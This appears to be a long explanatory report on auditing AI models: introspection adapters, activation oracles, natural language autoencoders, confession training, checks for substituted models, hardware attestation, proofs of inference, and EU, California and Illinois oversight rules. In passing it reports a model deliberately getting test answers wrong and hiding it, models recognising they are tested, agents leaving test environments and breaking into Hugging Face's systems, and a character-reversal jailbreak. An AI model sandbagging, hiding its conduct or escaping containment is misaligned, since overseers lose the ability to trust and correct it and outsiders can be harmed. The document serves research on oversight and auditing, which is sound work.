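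(0.01 × 0.330) / (0.01 × 0.330 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 0.021

Her suspicion rises from 1% to about 2%, because an underperforming model is only about twice as likely as one of the others to give the report.

Asking again would probably add little evidence, because every report comes from the same weights and the same adapter. If something irrelevant about the model makes the adapter describe it as underperforming, such as a style of reply that resembles that of the underperforming copies the adapter was trained on, the adapter will probably make the same mistake every time. Ten reports would raise her suspicion to about 94% only if they were independent pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds.

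In an extreme case, repeated questioning can add very little evidence. Suppose that 48% of innocent models claim to underperform in 33% of responses, and the other 52% never do. The average over innocent models is still 15.8%. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions and gets 330 such claims knows the model's rate very accurately, but nearly half of innocent models have the same rate. Her suspicion is still about 2%, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.48) ≈ 0.021. If every innocent model instead had a rate close to 15.8%, the same 330 claims would be almost conclusive. She needs to know how much innocent models differ from one another, which she can't learn by asking the suspect more questions.

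Shenoy and colleagues concede that a broader set of comparison models might show more variation. They had only two underperforming models to test, and no harmless version of Llama 70B as a control. The adapter's reports are also a reason for caution. They typically stated that the model would answer certain questions wrongly unless the user supplied a password, which was true of the practice copies but not of the models being tested.

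### Reading the activations instead

Another approach leaves the tested model unchanged and trains a second model to describe the tested model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the original model to answer questions about activations inserted into the copy. The engineer could record the shopping assistant's activations just before it replies and ask the oracle which brand the assistant is about to recommend.

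The prompt to the oracle contains some placeholder tokens followed by the question. At each placeholder, the researchers change the oracle's own activations h by adding the recorded activations v:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The vertical bars mean a vector's magnitude. If h has magnitude 10 and v has magnitude 40, the formula divides v by 4 before adding it. This is steering with a vector taken from another model.

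The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and some are requests for the words before or after a passage. None of the activations in training come from fine-tuned models, but the oracle can still reveal things that fine-tuning has added. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In *AuditBench*, oracles were the most effective tool that used internals.

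An oracle can be right without reading the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The shop's engineer would face this problem, since an oracle that recovered the customer's request could guess the likely brand from the request alone. An oracle can also use details in a question to invent an answer. When researchers at Anthropic asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

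Those researchers prefer a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder, described in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses three copies of a model. The first is the model being tested, which stays as it is. The verbaliser, V, turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor, R, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activations and the recovered ones:

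L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

Scoring the autoencoder doesn't require knowing what the activations mean, because the score depends only on how accurately it reconstructs them. The researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variation. The researchers' autoencoder explained 60 to 80%.

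The score does not require the text to be true or readable, so the two copies could have invented a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words. But the explanations do contain falsehoods. While Claude was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one explanation quoted a line about a white jacket, though no such line appeared in the conversation. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur from one token to the next.

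Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test on another version of the model that tries to please reward models. An AI auditor had to discover the single motive behind the model's odd habits without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals.

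The introspection adapter never identified this kind of goal, although the tests used different models and scoring. The auditors also had help that a real audit would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier research had already found signs of the motive, and explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer didn't mention it. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held information from the invented documents about reward models. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activations it was given.

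### Asking for a confession

OpenAI has tried training the model itself to report its failings after each answer. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user as usual. A second message then asks for a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure in a quarter of the training.

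One user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required number even when the count was wrong, as in the opening sentence, which is labelled 12 but has 11 words. It wrote in its confession that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* describes a more worrying case, in which the model was given a test with a hidden rule that its knowledge would be deleted if it scored above 50%. It deliberately got half the answers wrong, hid this in its reply and admitted it in the confession.

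OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A false negative is an answer in which the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. If the rate is a share of all answers, as this definition suggests, the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed could be much higher. The model would fail to confess 11% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

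OpenAI says that nearly all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. This suggests that deception was rare, but it also limits what confessions can cover. The shopping assistant has no instruction to treat brands equally, so its confession could get full marks for honesty without mentioning Ostrel.

### Whose account is it?

Each of these methods changes some weights before anyone gets a report, but they don't all change the same ones.

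| Method | What writes the report | What the report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | The tested model with an add-on | Habits acquired in fine-tuning |
| Activation oracle | A retrained copy of the original model | The activations it receives |
| Natural language autoencoder | A retrained copy of the tested model | The activations at one token |
| Confession training | The tested model, after retraining | Its latest answer |

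The shopping assistant might say that it favours Ostrel when the adapter is attached, but without the adapter it says that it favours no brand. It would therefore be misleading to quote the admission as something the retailer's assistant would say.

The admission may still contain information from the assistant. The adapter is identical for every model, so if it produces correct and different reports for different models, the difference must come from the models. Shenoy and colleagues found further support by shrinking the adapter. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a fixed list can't contain the right answer for each of many models. In one copy that attached safety warnings to every sentence, they also found words about hazards and protective gear in the middle layers without the adapter.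 These words faded before the last layers, so they didn't reach the reply. The researchers conclude that the adapter brings out information the models already have, though they don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

This argument supports only correct reports. When the adapter produces a report that a harmless model plays down medical emergencies, the idea comes from the adapter's training. An auditor can't tell from a single report whether it is correct.

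It might also matter whether a model explains itself or another model explains it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features represent, how their activations affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced the output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This favours methods in which the tested model, or a close copy, produces the explanation. Zeng and colleagues found less consistent results when they compared how well models predict behaviour. Li and colleagues also took their reference answers from existing methods of studying model internals, so their models may have learned those methods' mistakes.

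### Checking a report when nobody knows the answer

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can score the model's report of it because they know what the flaw is. An auditor of a real model doesn't have that knowledge, but she can test the report's implications.

If the shopping assistant reports that it favours Ostrel when the adapter is attached, the tester should remove the adapter and run her kettle trials on the assistant that customers use. It doesn't matter that the adapter altered the model that produced the report, because her evidence comes from the trials. As with an ordinary confession, she also needs a comparison, which she can get by attaching the adapter to other fine-tuned versions of the general-purpose model.

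Sometimes a report leads people to a cause they can inspect. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that, well before it began its reply, the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanations alone would have been weak evidence, but they helped the researchers decide what to look for.

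A belief that a model never states is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who allowed the company to train on them. The researchers had no record of what Claude believed to compare these results with, so they changed things that should affect the belief. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were small enough to be chance. When they steered the model towards or away from representing a test, the measure moved in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between tests, but the researchers warn that the percentages don't measure how strongly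 or how often the model held the belief.

An auditor could estimate what a method misses by planting a known flaw in a copy of the real model and checking whether the method finds it. The estimate would probably be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually throughout training.

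Reports about goals are the hardest to test. If a model says "I favour Ostrel", an auditor can check by asking it to compare two kettles. If it reports a hidden objective, the auditor first has to work out how that objective would change its behaviour. Some objectives might have no visible effect until the model had an opportunity that no tester could safely give it.

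## How can a tester know that the model tested is the model in use?

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. A model with almost the same name had just reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the ranked model was a conversation-optimised variant that the public couldn't get.

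Meta had labelled the variant "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, but readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the version they could download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that LMArena would add the released version and tighten its rules (quoted in part in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons (The Decoder, 2025). When the released version got its own entry, it ranked below several older models. LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

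People voted for a real model and readers attributed its score to a different one, so this could happen without anyone faking a result.

### What can change behind a name

A provider can also keep a model's name while changing the system behind it, for example by retraining the weights or swapping in a smaller, cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a less deliberate case, in which a busy service sends some requests to another version to balance the load.

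The provider can also store the same weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version needs less hardware. This rounding slightly changes what the model writes.

Other changes do not alter the weights. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter that blocks some replies, give the model a tool such as web search, or adjust how randomly it picks each token. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from substitution. A provider may sincerely consider a service labelled "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to be the same model even though its configuration has changed since the evaluation.

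Users often can't see exactly which version of a model they are using. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared seven Claude models through Anthropic's website, which doesn't display a fixed version identifier, so the study had to rely on the visible model names and the time of each test.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. Cai and colleagues asked several open models to identify themselves. The models usually gave the right family and developer, but when asked how many weights they had or whether someone had quantised them, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then placed the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." before the conversation. Models made by Google, Mistral and Alibaba mostly identified themselves as LLaMA.

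### Comparing the answers

Suppose the tester has a trusted copy of the shopping assistant and knows that it answers "Ostrel" to a certain question 60% of the time. She suspects that the website now runs a substitute that gives this answer 50% of the time. The number of times she has to ask the website is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 190

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means she would wrongly report a change one time in 20 when the assistant was unchanged. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means she would detect the substitute four times in five. In 190 calls she would expect 114 "Ostrel" answers from the trusted model, and would report a change if she got 100 or fewer, or 128 or more. If she had to estimate the 60% from a sample too, she would need about 390 calls to each version. To detect a drop from 60% to 59%, she would need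 about 19,000 calls even if she knew the 60% exactly.

A test like this uses one answer to one question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies instead. They put the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy. To measure how similar two replies are, they line them up and count the positions where both have the same token. They then calculate:

distance = average match within the copy's replies + average match within the service's replies − 2 × average match between the two

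Suppose two replies from the copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the service also match at 12, and a reply from the copy and one from the service match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas two samples from the same model would give a distance near 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, she can conclude that the service differs from the copy.

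The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that hide a statistical watermark in their text, using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. It did much worse against the mildest change, storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts came from Wikipedia. The retailer's training might therefore show up in replies unrelated to kettles.

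In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 paid services for four Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though according to the paper the company learned of the work only on its release. A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

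The test also needs a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for paid AI services, found no other defence that a customer can run alone against a dishonest provider. But a customer of a closed model, whose weights are secret, can only compare its replies with earlier ones. This could reveal that the model has changed, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

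Checking whether outputs match exactly doesn't work even for open models. Cai and colleagues set services and local copies of two models to always pick the most likely token, but their outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions that the number of requests a server processes together can affect its arithmetic, which is one harmless reason for a mismatch.

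### Providers who cheat

A provider who expects an audit can make a substituted model harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent a fifth of its requests to a quantised copy and the rest to the real model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test.

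Researchers have since designed tests that are harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's reply among replies from a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the service's reply is equally likely to take any rank, so ranks that cluster at one end are suspicious. *AgentProv* (2026) instead checks which tools a model picks when several would do the job, because these habits vary between models.

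Some paid services appear to sell one model under another's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, using a program that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. What two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China.

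Even when the program reported a match, the model could perform much worse than it did through the official service. Through Google's official service, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly. Through the three resellers, it answered only about 37% correctly, yet the program identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but the resellers may have changed a setting that the program doesn't detect.

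The resellers' versions also looked safer. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters, Google's version scored 0.90 for harmfulness on one set of requests, and the resellers' versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A safety researcher who used a reseller to save money would have underestimated how easily people could misuse the official model.

Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six services of their own, three of which secretly ran a substitute model. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged the genuine services 4.67% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.67% of the time. At those rates, if 11 in 24 services on the market ran a substitute, about one in seven of those that passed the test would be running one.

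### A signed report from the machine

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers can reliably catch a provider determined to hide that it has swapped the model. The alternative is attestation, in which the provider's machine supplies evidence of what it is running.

Someone first computes a hash of the model's weights, a short string calculated from them. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The provider then loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with, if it works as designed. This environment hashes what it loads. Code fixed in the hardware hashes the first layer of software, and each layer hashes the next before starting it, so no program supplies its own hash. The chip signs the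 list of hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the roles in this process in *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The table applies these roles to the shopping assistant.

| Role | What it involves | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
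| Attester | Producing the signed evidence | The machine that runs the assistant |
| Endorser | Vouching for the hardware | The chipmaker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplying the expected hashes | The tester, who hashed the copy she tested |
| Verifier | Checking the evidence | An independent checking service |
| Relying Party | Deciding what to do about the result | A customer or regulator |

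The result can reach the customer in two ways. In the "passport" model, the machine gets its result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each customer. In the "background-check" model, the customer receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Either way, the evidence must be recent, or the retailer could keep showing last month's report.

The hardware measures the language model's weights from outside, so the result does not depend on whether the model can introspect or would lie.

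A hash of the weights alone would not reveal a new system prompt, filter or tool. If the retailer put its preference for Ostrel in a hidden instruction, the hash would still match that of the general-purpose model. The tester should therefore insist that the signed measurements cover everything that affects the replies.

### Attesting the test as well

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from the model to its test results. The method suits a developer who won't show an auditor the weights and an auditor who won't show the developer the test questions. Each encrypts its files so that only the protected environment can read them. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, the environment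 checks the model's hash against the log, runs the model only if the hash matches, and signs each reply.

The researchers tried this in Amazon's protected environment with Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unquantised model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. If each reply in the tester's 1,000 kettle trials were 100 tokens long, generating the replies would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

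Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU, not from the protection. Cai and colleagues measured the protection alone on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with a protected mode. It reduced tokens per second by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9% with 64 at once. Schnabl and colleagues chose the simpler hardware partly for its wide compatibility, and they noted that the protected mode didn't yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

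Quantisation causes a further problem. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit a smaller, quantised version of a model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. The statement would be true, but the two versions don't behave identically. In the paper's tests, the quantised model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the unquantised one 58.9%. More testing is needed to establish whether an audit of one is good evidence about the other.

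Attestation also requires trusting the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected environments, for example by inferring secrets from memory use or timing. Running the audit on several makes of hardware would let outsiders choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any of them could leak the weights or the questions.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A developer can avoid relying on the chip by proving mathematically that certain weights produced a certain output. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) convert a model into a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, the developer computes a short proof that weights with a given hash satisfy all the constraints, and therefore that those weights produce the given answer to that question. The proof doesn't reveal the weights,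 and anyone can check it.

A customer who doubts a later reply can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. The developer can send the reply immediately and the proof afterwards, or prove only a random sample of replies. Random challenges would make it risky to substitute other weights regularly, but proving one reply doesn't prove that the others came from the same weights.

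In 2024, producing one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file, even for a toy language model with 250,000 weights. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds.

Specialised systems have since made proofs practical for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, 28,000 times as many as the toy model. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for its own system on a model with 32 billion weights, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a model with 13 billion. At Sable's rate, proving a 500-token exchange would take roughly 8 to 12 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret, so it suits open models better than closed ones. A rival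 system, FlashProve, keeps them secret and takes a similar time for each weight it uses.

Some checks take less computation than a full proof but give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the activations in a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. The customer can check them in 12.44 milliseconds. One check covers far less of the calculation than a full proof does.

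Every version of this relies on someone having published the right hash. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a model separately, the customer's software has to compare the hash of the weights with the model's announced identity. A model card would be a sensible place to publish the hash, because readers could then confirm that the card describes the model they are using and not an earlier version.

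### A biased model with a valid signature

If the hardware can be trusted, attestation is the only account a machine can give of itself that an outsider can verify mathematically. But it only identifies the model that ran, which may still be unsafe. Even if the retailer attested every reply, its assistant would still recommend the Ostrel kettle 710 times in 1,000. Proofs of test results have the same limit. South and colleagues write that such a result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

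Attestation would stop a provider from sending the tester's questions to a better-behaved model. It would not stop a model from detecting the test and behaving well for the tester but badly for the customer, because the weights and their hash would be the same in both cases.

A hash also can't show how much a model has changed. The weights would have a new hash if the retailer retrained the assistant to recommend Ostrel every time, but also if it made a rounding change that no customer would notice. In both cases the tester would have to run her kettle trials again.

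## Who may test AI models directly, and who must rely on documents?

Anyone can question a chatbot that is open to the public, and that was all the access the tester needed to run her kettle trials on the shopping assistant. The developer decides who may see a model's weights, training data or unreleased versions, unless a law gives someone else the right to see them.

### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

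The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, separate powers to demand documents about a model and to test it. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any other information it needs to check that they are obeying the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, say what the Commission wants and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

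*Article 92* covers tests. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model if the information from Article 91 isn't enough to show whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause), particularly after the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. For these investigations, it doesn't have to show that the documents were inadequate. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can fine a developer who refuses access.

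Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office needs to know how developers trained their models and what those models can do. Documents are the only practical source for much of the information about training, but their information about capabilities comes mostly from tests that the developer chose and ran.

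Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". The AI Office would learn rather little about a language model from source code alone, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The Commission went much further in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. It can now ask for the weights, for access to the machines that host the model, and for the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's employees have. An evaluator with these rights could build probes, steer the model and patch its activations.

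The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. If the developer saw the test questions, it could train the model to answer them.

None of this would help much with the shopping assistant. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems that the models' own developers build on them, while national authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems. A national authority would probably be responsible for the retailer's assistant. If the Commission tested the underlying general-purpose model, it would find no bias towards Ostrel, because the retailer added that later.

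### Questions from Brussels

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The AI Office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with it. In the other set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

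The Commission was still analysing replies when it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Both companies had reported incidents in which agents left their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cybersecurity exercise. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

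Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even under threat of a fine. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

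As far as public reports up to early December show, the Commission has not yet used Article 92, but it seems to be preparing to. The etailment article *EU-Kommission* (2026) cites a report by the German technology site Heise that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, so it is a forum in Bovens's full sense.

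### Disclosure in California, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any, and it has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

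California can still go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state has sued OpenAI, and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit may let the state obtain internal records that SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish.

Illinois has chosen a different approach in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits depends on what the auditors get to see, since an "audit" might mean a year spent inside a company or a week spent reading its system cards.

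### What the auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. That depends largely on how much the auditor has to accept on the company's word.

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and her conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At level 2, she sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. At level 3, she relies on still fewer assumptions. At level 4, she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything significant.

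In a level 1 audit of the retailer, the auditor might run kettle trials on a copy of the assistant that the retailer supplied, and accept the retailer's word that its website runs the same version. For level 2, she might also read the training conversations and interview the people who chose them. To reach level 4, she would have to rule out the possibility that the retailer had prepared a fairer copy for her visit or kept a second set of records.

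Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials to make them feasible at a reasonable cost. Level 4 is difficult because, although attestation might eventually prove which model a machine ran, no hash can prove that a company has handed over all its records.

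The researchers argue that publishing more documents can't replace these audits, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret those details. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only her conclusions. Companies already share files on these terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

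An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks, so the researchers want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An annual audit alone would fall well short of this, so they would add reviews after major releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

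The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. All three do this kind of work and would gain from a rule requiring it. But the researchers also recommend constraints on auditors, including accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors.

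### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, developers and evaluators have mostly argued about embedded assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines these as assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends that developers begin with how they monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

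*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why outsiders need to be present early in a model's development. Until recently, external evaluators often got only the final version, shortly before release. But a company may use a model internally long before then, and some of the most serious failures could happen during that time. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The third limitation is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

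Anthropic pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic's arrangement is with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the evaluators' statements and on OpenAI's description, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

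| Evaluator | What it is to find out | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, flagged behaviour |
| METR | How a model misbehaved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including in ways OpenAI missed | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
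| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests after training are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

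Goodfire, a lab that specialises in model internals, differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work may make models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check.

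### What OpenAI can withhold

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they can see relevant code and data, read models' reasoning from training runs and the rewards it earned, and question intermediate versions of models. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

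A clean report is weaker evidence when evaluators see only some of a company's records, and it may be no evidence at all if the company chose which ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the records contain evidence of a serious problem, and that evaluators who saw all of them would find it 80% of the time. If they see everything and report nothing, her estimate falls to about 2%, since (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022. If they see a random half of the records, they would find the problem only 40% of the time, and a clean report lowers her estimate to about 6%. If someone at the company knew which half contained the evidence and withheld it, a clean report would leave her estimate at 10%. The evaluators would have read the same number of files in the last two cases, and they might not be able to tell which case they were in.

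The rules also restrict Apollo Research's contact with OpenAI staff. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

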